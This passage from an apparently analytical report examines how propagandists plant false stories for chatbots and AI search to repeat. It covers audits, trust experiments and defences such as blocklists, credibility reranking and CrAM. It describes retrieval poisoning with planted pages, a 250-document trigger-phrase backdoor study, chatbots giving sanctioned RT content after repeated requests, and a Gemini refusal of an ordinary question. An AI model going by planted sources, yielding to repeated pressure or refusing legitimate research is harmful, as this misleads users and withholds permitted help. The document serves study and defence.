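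An auditor could measure this by inventing false claims that nobody has published and asking about them in the same leading way. If chatbots agreed with 15% of the invented claims and 33% of the planted ones, planting would account for at most about 18 percentage points of the 33. Without such a baseline, auditors who use leading questions will tend to blame propagandists for errors the chatbots would have made anyway.

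Search behaviour also complicates the coding. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Counting links alone would have missed some of what Claude retrieved, so the researchers had to read the text of its answers to work out where the claims came from. GDI also found that Claude read more Russian state-aligned sites than Mistral but drew its answers from fewer of them, so the number of such sites a model reads does not reliably predict what it will write. In NPR's test, however, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded.

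### The settings on the foundation's pages

Besides testing models, Demos examined the foundation's web pages for signs that someone had built them for AI. Miller reports that 98% of the audited pages gave AI crawlers permission to extract unlimited text. The pages also contained many statistics and few hedges, and they attributed claims through chains of invented sources. He thinks models mistake these features for authority. One of the researchers told Euronews that the Russians had surrounded the documents with "hundreds of little technical details" to make them visible, and called this information warfare.

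The permission comes from an instruction in a page's code, "max-snippet:-1", which tells search engines they may show an excerpt of any length. A standard plugin for WordPress, the popular website software, adds it automatically, according to the blog flyingpenguin. The blog's author also found the instruction on the Demos page announcing the report and on the Euronews article about it.

This objection largely defeats the argument from the setting. A feature is evidence of targeting only if it is more common on sites that target AI than on sites that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of deliberate targeting was 50% before anyone looked at the code, and that every site that targets AI has the setting on 98% of its pages. If ordinary sites have it on 90% of theirs, finding it raises the probability to 52%. If they have it on only 10%, the probability rises to 91%.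 Two examples from respectable sites are too few to show which figure is closer, but a default in widely used software is likely to be common. Demos could test this by checking a few hundred unrelated WordPress sites.

The writing style is weak evidence as well. Propagandists used precise figures, confident assertions and invented experts long before language models existed, because these persuade people. It isn't clear that they also persuade models, since adding scientific references did not make text more persuasive to models in Wan and colleagues' experiments.

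None of this affects the 16.6%, because the models treated the foundation as a legitimate source whether or not its webmaster had thought about AI. The 30.9% is harder to interpret. Nilsson-Julien describes these answers as addressing the topic while leaving users unaware that the source was under sanctions. If an answer relied on the foundation's article, that omission is a clear case of the third step, dropping the origin. But an answer that used other sources to discuss Ukraine's power shortages had no such origin to disclose. Adding the two figures to get 47.5% would count both kinds of answer as failures.

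Flyingpenguin's other objections are less persuasive. The blog suggests that the test design may be producing the 16.6% figure, because NewsGuard got the same result when it tested chatbots on Australian election falsehoods in May 2025. But the two audits used different claims, models and coding, and with so many audits, two will occasionally match to a decimal place.

### Secret prompts and free advertising

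NewsGuard declined to give NZZ its full list of prompts, according to flyingpenguin. Alyukov and colleagues published theirs, along with the materials for repeating the study. When prompts are public, companies can fix the answers to those prompts without fixing anything else. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google told Huo that some of the responses to her queries had already been updated. Repeating the same questions now would show an improvement that might not extend to any other story. But outsiders can't check NewsGuard's 33% rate without seeing the questions, and the rate helps promote a product that NewsGuard sells. NewsGuard could release the prompts once it has stopped using them.

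Some of the researchers worry that the audits help the propagandists. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. According to flyingpenguin, they have also pointed out that Margarita Simonyan, the head of RT, cites Western research as proof that RT works. The Social Design Agency, for example, could cite the "33 percent" figure in its next proposal.

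This is a reason to state the rates carefully, but not to stop measuring them. Audits also go out of date quickly. In a comment on the dispute, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that "groomed" behaviour isn't necessarily stable, because companies keep updating their models and safeguards. Every chatbot version that NewsGuard and Alyukov et al. tested in spring 2025 now has a successor.

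## How often people meet such answers, and whether they believe them

Auditors deliberately ask chatbots about false stories, but most people use chatbots for other things. An audit's failure rate therefore doesn't measure how many people have read a planted story in an AI answer. That number also depends on how many people use these tools for news and what they ask. Audits also don't test whether readers believe the story more, which is the last of the four steps.

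### Who asks, and about what

About 10% of Americans say they get news from chatbots, and 60% say they read AI summaries of search results, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). In Britain, as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. That figure comes from a survey of 2,499 people in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025).

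The summaries therefore reach far more people than chatbots do as a source of news, and they handled false stories worse in NPR's test. But they don't appear for every search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches run from the United States in March and April 2026, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Aral and colleagues found a higher overall rate of 67% for the United States in 2025, probably because their queries included far more questions.

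Someone who has heard a rumour may well type it as a question, which makes a summary more likely. But Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also found that Google showed markedly fewer summaries on politically sensitive topics. Their overall rates don't show which effect is stronger for a rumour about a politician.

There is much less information about what people ask. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) used Search Arena, a public dataset of 24,069 queries and conversations with AI search tools from spring 2025. Of the 11,185 different English queries in the dataset, 1,325 (12%) were on topics related to politics or health. The rest covered subjects such as sport, music, gaming and legal advice. The people in this dataset may not be typical users, and the 12% includes ordinary questions about vaccines or elections. These figures don't show how often people ask about planted stories.

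This gap matters more than the disagreement between auditors, whose main repetition rates differ by a factor of about 14. The usage figures above are consistent with one in 1,000 questions touching on a planted story, but also with one in 100,000, a difference of a factor of 100. Google and OpenAI could narrow that range using their own records.

### What the tools cite

Outsiders can't see what people ask AI search tools, but they can ask their own questions and count the sources cited in the answers. An answer may link to a false story in order to debunk it, so these counts are better evidence of which pages the tools retrieve than of whether they present false stories as true.

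*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested chat assistants on 100 claims about subjects prone to misinformation, including health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. The researchers asked about each claim while posing both as a fact-checker and as someone who already believed it, then used a media-rating database to help rate the websites the assistants cited.

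| Assistant | Average sources per chat | Non-credible share of rated sources | Chats that cited a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 1.1% | 4% |

The last two columns give very different impressions of the same answers. GPT-5 cited 20 sources in an average chat, so one bad source would be only 5% of that chat's total but would still put it among the 15% of chats with at least one. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a reader who skims the links, and the higher one for someone who wants to get a planted page into the model's input at all.

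Vykopal and colleagues took their claims from fact-checkers' articles, so every claim had already been debunked. About 89% of the chats with GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site. These conditions favor chatbots and are almost the opposite of a data void, so the rates could be much worse for a story that nobody has checked yet. In GPT-5's slower "thinking" mode, 0.4% of its rated sources were non-credible, compared with 2.2% without it.

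ISD put 15 broader questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages and got 300 answers (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Nearly 18% cited a source attributed to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% for "malicious" ones that demanded material to support such a view.

The 11% is the most relevant figure for ordinary readers, but it comes from about 11 answers. ISD's category is also broad, covering RT, Sputnik and official government channels as well as covert operations and sites tied to Russian intelligence. Gemini, for example, cited a report by Russia's foreign ministry about "terrorist crimes committed by the Kiev regime". A ministry's website is a legitimate source for the ministry's claims if the answer makes clear whose claims they are. ISD counted the citations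 but did not record whether each answer made this clear.

Only two of the links in ISD's test led to the Pravda network. Vykopal and colleagues found around 130 citations of disinformation sources on the war, and tied roughly three quarters of them to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. ISD asked about subjects that get plenty of news coverage, such as peace talks and refugees, while Vykopal and colleagues asked about specific false stories that Russian campaigns had spread. This fits the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found.

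One of ISD's examples comes close to laundering in the strict sense. When researchers asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, it cited an English article that azerbaycan.com had reposted from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. A reader who checked the link's address would have seen an Azerbaijani website and might not have suspected that the article came from RT. The link also appeared next to verified sources on the same subject.

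In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, asked six chatbots directly for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok provided summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe refused at first but complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused throughout.

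People who ask for RT's headlines know their source, so this test provides little evidence about laundering. It does show that chatbots can still reach these outlets despite EU sanctions. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026), the three chatbots sometimes produced their summaries after coming across pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions, but RSF found that they did not consistently mention this to users.

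Traffic figures give a rough idea of how many people follow such links. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports an estimate that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites in the last quarter of 2025, or about 23,000 a week. Early that year, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users. Even if every visit came from ChatGPT, that would be about one a week for every 17,000 users. Some of those visitors presumably wanted to read RT. But the figures don't include readers who take in the claim without clicking.

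Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how often AI search cites AI-written pages. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through a tool that detects AI-written text. It classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. Some of those pages may be accurate, since a company or a hospital may use AI to write a page. The tool would also flag the fake local newspapers run by Storm-1516, and it doesn't distinguish between accurate and false pages.

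Researchers also disagree about whether AI Overviews use worse sources than ordinary search. Aral and colleagues found that the overviews cited more low-credibility sites and fewer high-credibility ones. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the sites cited in the overviews were more credible than those in the search results beside them. They attribute the conflict partly to measurement, because they gave each site a numerical score, whereas Aral and colleagues used broad categories. The two teams also used different queries in different years. Either team could be right about the average, but we can't learn much from it about planted pages, which make up a tiny part of it.

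### Links that don't support the text

A link helps a reader trace a claim only if the claim came from the linked page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split the overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve, though some of these may have had support in parts of the pages that their software missed.

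The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports on a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the *New York Times*. With Google's Gemini 3 model, 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly, but readers could not verify 56% of those correct answers from the links, up from 37% with the older Gemini 2. Google said the study had "serious holes".

The 56% and the 11% are quite compatible. Oumi counted an overview as fully supported only if its sources backed every claim in it. If each claim has an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, the chance that an overview with seven claims contains at least one such claim is

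1 − 0.89⁷ = 56%

The match is a coincidence, since the two teams used different questions and the number seven is only an example. But it shows how a modest error rate per claim can leave most answers with at least one error.

The counting method doesn't explain the results for health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,610 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. About 43% were therefore unsupported, roughly four times the rate that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was on none of the cited pages.

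Long questions may explain part of the difference. The health questions had a median length of 31 words, and many included details that no single web page would cover. The two teams also used different automated checkers. Agnoli and colleagues' checker matched human coders' judgments on 81 of 100 statements and was too strict on 16 of the other 19. The researchers corrected their estimate for this, but it is still quite uncertain because the correction is based on only 100 statements.

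In the health overviews, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation, and 327 of the 3,481 overviews cited no sources. Sources were missing most often on high-risk questions, where 17.6% of overviews had none, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions.

An unsupported claim can still be true, as Oumi's results show, and Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was. But a bad link can make a planted story appear to come from a more reputable source than it did. ChatGPT's model consults many more pages than it cites, so a claim from an uncited page could appear beside a link to Reuters. Meta AI did something similar when it attributed the story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to *Le Point*. None of these studies shows how often this happens, because they checked whether the cited page supported the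 claim without tracing where the claim came from.

In early 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The tools sometimes linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the original. These models are now old, and few people use a chatbot this way, but the tools made errors in the information a reader would need to find a story's origin.

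The tools also gave little sign of doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and signalled a lack of confidence only 15 times.

### Whether an AI answer adds authority

The best experiment on trust suggests that people are slightly wary of AI answers. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited a representative sample of 4,927 American adults and showed them answers to nine questions, on subjects from gun control to vaccine schedules. Some participants saw the text as an AI answer, and others saw the same text as ordinary search results. Both groups rated whether it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy.

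On average, participants trusted the text less, and were less willing to share it, when they thought AI had written it. The difference in trust is the less certain of the two because its statistical significance changed when Li and Aral reanalysed the data with another method. Still, there is no sign that an "AI" label makes readers trust a text more than they would in ordinary search results.

Adding links increased trust, and invalid or invented links increased it as much as valid ones. The result is clear when averaged over all nine questions, but individually, only the questions about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI showed a significant effect. Perhaps people already had firm opinions about gun control and immigration.

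Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. Checking may have made them more sceptical, but participants decided for themselves whether to check, so people who were already sceptical may have checked more.

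Most readers probably don't check AI answers. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis in which Google users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. People who get a summary may be asking simpler questions, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicking. However, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a randomised field experiment in which summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

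Researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 20 people who use AI for news. Participants scanned the citations for names like CNN or the *New York Times* and, if they found one, could trust the answer without clicking the link. Some called this a "transitive property", according to CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026). The sample is small, but the finding fits the experiments with bad links. People with this habit could believe a planted story because the same answer includes a CNN link, even if CNN never reported the story.

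People can trust a text without changing their minds. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) measured attitudes directly. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Attitudes shifted towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read the favourable summary would hold a more favourable view than one who read no summary about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

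That is a modest effect from a single paragraph. The summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. The summaries that stressed benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue. A planted story about an invented event is new to everyone, so its readers might be easier to persuade, although the summaries that stressed harms did not have more effect on people who knew less.

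The experiment compared a summary with no summary, so it can't show whether the effect came from AI or from reading one more one-sided paragraph. The same words in a newspaper or on a blog might have had just as much effect.

People may also underestimate how much a summary affects them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries together with user reviews and said they relied more on the reviews. But the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way. This makes Li and Aral's main result less reassuring, because it depends on what people said about their own trust, and readers who distrust AI can still remember what it told them.

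### Caveats

Many AI answers that repeat a false story also include a warning somewhere. Li and Aral's experiment suggests that warnings can work if readers notice them. Trust fell when the researchers highlighted passages in which the model had low confidence, and fell by less when they highlighted high-confidence passages as well. A general explanation of how AI search works, including its drawbacks, had no effect on average.

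A caveat in the sixth paragraph, like the one Meta AI gave about the soldiers in France, may affect readers much less than a coloured highlight. Xu, Dash and colleagues found that a summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes somewhat more than the same summary in the middle, so position seems to matter. But they moved the whole summary, and none of these experiments tested whether moving a caveat within an answer makes readers miss it.

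### From a planted page to a changed mind

Ordinary search can also lead people to believe false stories. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (*Nature*, 2024), Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online to check a false news article became more likely to believe it. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality pages, as searches in a data void would. Any harm from AI search has to be measured against this baseline, since many people without a chatbot would have searched for the story anyway.

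*Conversational AI increases political knowledge* provides the only direct comparison here of how chatbots and internet searches affect beliefs. In its randomised trials, with 2,858 participants in total, talking to a chatbot made people more likely to believe true political information and less likely to believe misinformation, but searching the internet themselves helped just as much. Mike Caulfield, the digital literacy expert, told Huo that he now prefers to start with AI tools when he looks for sources outside his own field, partly because they sometimes assess a source's credibility. The trials measured chatbots' average effect on political knowledge, though, and a tool that helps on average can still mislead the few people who ask about a false story on the day someone plants it.

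Whether an AI answer launders a planted story depends on whether people trust the answer more than the site where the story first appeared. They could trust it less than Google's ordinary results and still trust it far more than a Pravda page or the "Flagstaff Post". An AI answer could also do harm by spreading a story to more people, even if it adds no authority. So few people visit the Pravda site aimed at the United States that a chatbot repeating one of its stories to a few thousand people would reach several times the site's monthly audience.

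The evidence is weakest on belief, because few studies follow a planted claim through to its effect on readers. Liu and colleagues planted claims but did not go beyond the AI tools' answers, while Li and Aral started with Google's finished answers and had no planted claim to follow. To connect the two, a researcher could take a false story that an AI tool has actually repeated and randomly assign volunteers to see the original page, a page of search results, or the AI answer with its links and caveats. Volunteers would rate how much they believed the claim before reading, just after, and again a few weeks later. This would be fairly easy to do ethically, unlike planting a political story on the web, because the researcher could tell every participant afterwards that the story was false.

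## Filtering and weighting sources

An AI company can choose which websites its model uses and how much weight each one gets. The simplest filter blocks sites known for planting stories.

### Exclusion lists

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested a blocklist of 191 websites on Claude. The listed sites appeared in the search results behind 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and behind one with it. But the answers did not clearly improve. Claude agreed with the contested claim in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other.

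The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) notes that these numbers are too small to show a difference. They are also too small to rule one out, since the margin of error is about 22 percentage points if the answers are independent. GDI had reason to hope for a better result, because it calls an exclusion list its core output and names search companies among those it serves.

Blocking every site on a list can still leave a false claim in the search results. The claim that Russia had taken Volnoye came from the Russian defence ministry, which any website can quote. If a search excludes TASS and Sputnik, the pages ranked below them move up, and those pages probably carry the same claim if no reliable outlet has covered the village. The same thing happened in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit after some chatbots stopped citing Pravda sites. Blocking websites also doesn't stop a model from repeating a claim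 because it was in its training data or because the user's question assumes it is true.

Blocking can hide where a claim comes from. Claude could tell users that every report on Volnoye went back to Sputnik and TASS because it had read Sputnik and TASS. With both blocked, it might have found the claim on an unfamiliar site and had no reason to connect it with the Russian state. An Azerbaijani site that reposts RT, like the one ChatGPT cited in ISD's test, would look independent if RT were blocked.

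Analysts also have to keep a list up to date as new sites appear. Pravda's developer, TigerWeb, once registered 25 portals in a day, and the fake Armenian encyclopedias lasted about five months at most. Finding such a site, working out who runs it and becoming sure enough to list it can easily take longer than an election campaign. Subdomains, which Pravda uses heavily, are easier to block because one entry can cover every subdomain of the same domain.

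### Credibility scores

A search tool can also keep a doubtful page but give it less weight. It can apply a credibility score at three points.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) ranks pages by multiplying each page's similarity to the question by a number assigned to its type of source. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) puts a credibility level beside each document in the prompt and trains the model to take it into account, a method called credibility-aware generation.

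The third place is the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

One method multiplies the attention on each document by that document's rescaled score, then adjusts the results so they again add up to 100%. It does this only in the parts of the model that contributed most to wrong answers in a trial.

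The table applies the ranking and attention methods to three pages, using invented numbers. It leaves out the attention given to the question itself.

| Page | Similarity | Score out of 10 | Similarity × score/10 | Attention before | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted site | 0.90 | 2 | 0.18 | 50% | 0% |
| Local newspaper | 0.70 | 6 | 0.42 | 30% | 43% |
| National newspaper | 0.60 | 10 | 0.60 | 20% | 57% |

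The planted page drops from first place to last in the ranking, and the model stops using it. But both methods only compare the pages with each other. In a data void with three planted pages that score 1, 2 and 3, the ranking still passes all three to the model, and CrAM gives full weight to the one that scores 3. If all three score the same, CrAM's formula divides by zero.

The reported gains are large when the scores are accurate. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's test on 120 health documents, the share of good results among the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the test assumes that labels identify the bad sources. Deng and colleagues gave models four good documents and one false one, first with perfect scores and then with scores from a language model. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later tested CrAM on harder questions that need facts from several documents.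 The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

| Condition | Deng and colleagues (TriviaQA) | Jiang and colleagues (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|
| No false document | 64.3 | 49.9 |
| One false document, no defence | 36.8 | 19.3 |
| CrAM with perfect scores | 64.4 | 50.8 |
| CrAM with a model's scores | 62.2 | 33.4 |
| Dropping documents with low scores from a model | 57.7 | 38.6 |

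CrAM undid all the damage in both studies when it had perfect scores. With a model's scores, it undid about nine tenths of the damage on TriviaQA but less than half on HotpotQA. Dropping the low-scoring documents beat CrAM in seven of Jiang and colleagues' nine comparisons with model-made scores. The quality of the scores seems to matter more than how the system applies them. Perfect scores exist only in experiments where the researchers added the false documents themselves.

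Jiang and colleagues' own method scores each claim in a document instead of the whole document. It reached 40.3% on HotpotQA when a model assigned the scores. The model checks whether the people and things in a claim are "authentic and established" and whether the stated relation between them holds. This would probably catch a claim about an invented Danish pilot, but it could also give a low score to a claim about a real official appointed last week.

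In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) took real search results for 225 products and replaced a real brand with an invented one in the top three pages. They then reordered the results to put editorial pages first, commercial pages second and pages that any user can write last. In six openly available models, the share of answers that recommended the fake brand fell from 50.4% to 42.1%.

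This may underestimate how well the defence works. The fake brand seems to have been added to the top three pages regardless of type, and only about a third of those pages were user-written. The re-ranking would therefore sometimes have moved an altered editorial page to the top, but few people who plant false stories can alter editorial pages.

Luo and Chen also told 12 models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands. The share of answers that mentioned a fake brand rose by 10.5 percentage points on average, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes a model focus on a name it would otherwise have ignored. Some of the rise may come from the scoring, which counted any mention of the fake brand, including warnings. Luo and Chen found that hardly any mentions were warnings, but they seem to have checked this only for the main test, and a model told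 to be cautious is more likely to name a brand to warn against it.

A single number also gives the model no details about the outlet to pass on to the reader. *MEDIAREF* (2026) proposes giving the model a short background check on the outlet, including its ownership and editorial practices. The model could then mention that the report came from a Russian state agency, even if it still used the report.

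### Who rates, and what they miss

Most websites have no rating. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) matched NewsGuard scores to only 16% of the posts that contained links, though many links presumably led to videos or shops rather than news. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that 62% of Gemini's answers cited only one site listed by Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), another rating service.

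A system has to give unrated sites some default score. A low default underrates new and local outlets, while a high one gives undeserved credibility to anyone who registers a new site. A language model can estimate the missing scores, but it has the same problem. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama rated one site low because it couldn't find information about it. MBFC also rates that site low, but Llama's reason was poor. Llama gave witneygazette.com a medium rating, against MBFC's high one, because it seemed to be a local news site with a narrow scope. The researchers say it isn't one, but a real local newspaper would have lost points in the same way.

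*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that models rated outlets higher or lower than NewsGuard did, depending on the outlets' political orientation. Human raters are accused of similar bias. The US government used an immigration policy to ban Clare Melford, chief executive of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), from the country. GDI announced in July 2026 that a federal court had stayed the policy. According to the wiki article *Global Disinformation Index*, GDI has received funding from Britain's foreign ministry, and in 2022 it classed a third of the Italian news sites it evaluated as high risk. An AI company that blocked a third of a country's news sites would create new data voids.

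Raters also have to cover the languages people ask questions in. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Latvian had the lowest rate despite having by far the fewest speakers, so a small language doesn't always do worst. The large supply of Russian state media probably matters more than the number of speakers. To protect Latvian voters, a rater should therefore begin with Russian-language sites.

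### Sites where anyone can write

A single score for a whole website works badly when anyone can write its pages. Reddit, Medium and YouTube each host both honest advice and planted recommendations on the same domain. In Luo and Chen's search results, the top page was user-written for more than half the questions.

Google says it generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. This is reasonable for a newspaper, but it also means that a planted post on a respected platform can benefit from the platform's reputation.

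Zhang and colleagues simulated an attack on research agents and found that blocking all such platforms stopped it. Blocking also cut the average number of sources per question from 12.5 to 10.2, because the agent did not search for replacements. They then tried statistical tests that flag odd wording, but planted snippets scored as more fluent than genuine ones, so a filter based on these tests would have removed real users' comments and kept the planted ones. Having a language model check every retrieved page would have increased the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, and the team did not test how well this would work.

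### Company rules and EU sanctions

Google's spam policies now cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the clarification to 15 May 2026 and says that it applied existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results.

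Several of Google's rules fit the Pravda network closely. Google forbids scraping feeds to generate many pages, including with automatic translation, and creating multiple sites to hide the scale of an operation. But the rules on mass-produced pages apply when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings, which Google has to infer. A single well-written false article on a fake newspaper's site provides much less evidence of that purpose. Google also prohibits publishing outside material on a site to exploit that site's reputation, but it generally exempts forums, press-release services and syndicated news, all of which someone planting a false story can use.

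In October 2026 Google revised its advice to platforms on preventing spam by their users. Schwartz reports in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (2026) that the advice now names tools for publishing shared pages, generated content and web apps. If platforms follow it, this could narrow the gap between the company that hosts a post and the company whose AI cites it.

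Some evidence suggests that Google enforces its rules. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports four spam updates in 2026 and measurements by Lily Ray, a search consultant. Ray looked at "best of" lists on which companies rank themselves first. AI Overviews now cite these lists less, and 83% of the Google AI answers that did cite one left the company out of their recommendations. Ray sells help to companies that Google has penalised, and her 100 queries were about business software. A planted political story doesn't rank an obvious beneficiary first, so it may be harder to spot.

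AI companies can also pay for reliable material. Crovitz, whose company sells ratings to AI firms, argued in 2024 that misinformation sites are often the only news sources AI models can access. Licensing newspaper articles would address that shortage of reliable news more directly than ratings would.

Governments have mostly acted against particular outlets. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). The measure, Council Regulation 2022/350, forbids operators from broadcasting the outlets' content or helping others do so, including over the internet. It predates ChatGPT and does not mention AI answers, so it is unclear whether a chatbot that summarises an RT article is distributing RT's content or describing it.

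Sanctioned material still reaches models. For Policy Genome's *Case* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked a model from the French company Mistral, in Russian, whether Armenia's 2026 election had denied voters a real choice. In two rounds, the search returned an article from fondsk.ru, a site belonging to a foundation under EU sanctions. The first time, the model repeated the article's arguments in the same order and concluded that voters had largely lost a full choice. The second time, it cited international observers, said that voters did have a choice, and credited the article's arguments to "some analysts". The second answer was much better, though it still didn't say who the analysts were.

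Filters on search results can't remove what a model has already learned. DFRLab says the only fix for planted material in a model's training is an expensive full retrain, and cites a 2025 study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise large models. That study trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is different from teaching them a false story. A good page found through live search can also correct a false claim the model has learned.

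### Filling a void early

A credibility score helps least when no reliable page covers the story, because the search has nothing to rank above the planted pages. Publishing a reliable page helps most in that case. If one page debunks the story and 20 planted pages repeat it, a search that weights pages by credibility will probably put the debunking page first, while a search that picks pages at random can easily miss it.

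Search tools could have found even a short public page naming the invented Danish pilot, unlike the military's email. An election office could also explain before the vote why a count may be slow or an app may fail. A page that people see only when they search draws less attention to a rumour than a television interview does.

Debunking a false story doesn't always correct chatbots' answers to related questions. In March 2026, the Armenian outlet CivilNet exposed fake videos in which two rock stars criticised Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan. Months later, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reported that four chatbots answered "yes" in 11 of 24 responses when asked whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Pashinyan.

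This is weak evidence that the debunk failed. The question was much broader than the fake videos, and Claude's example was a different musician, Serj Tankian. CivilNet could not find any such criticism from him, but he might have made some. A better test would be to ask about the two stars in the videos by name.

### Declining to answer

If a search finds only poor sources, the tool can report that it found no reliable answer. Models are bad at this even with clear instructions, as o3's use of 4chan showed.

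Luo and Chen tried to enforce caution by filtering the model's answers. One filter removed any brand that the model would not have named without searching. It caught 95% of the fakes but also discarded 68% of the genuine recommendations. Such a filter would make search nearly pointless for news, since a model's training data doesn't include yesterday's events.

Another filter kept a brand only if at least four of the ten retrieved pages mentioned it. It removed 90% of the fake brands, but also 63% of the genuine ones. It worked largely because Luo and Chen had altered only three pages. Someone who planted a fourth page could get a fake brand past the filter, which would still remove a small company mentioned only in one honest review.

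Refusals can also block ordinary questions. In *Whose Safety?*, Isackson (2026) complains that Gemini refused to answer a question in French about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris after a match. This is one anecdote in an opinion piece, but people who study propaganda need to be able to ask what propagandists said.

The right amount of caution depends on how often weak sources are right. Suppose a tool finds only weak sources for 100 questions, and those sources are right in 90 cases and planted in 10. If the tool declines to answer any of them, it prevents 10 false answers but withholds 90 true ones. This is justified only if a false answer does more than nine times as much harm as a missing true one. That may well be the case for an accusation against a candidate the day before a vote, but it is unlikely for the opening hours of a village museum.

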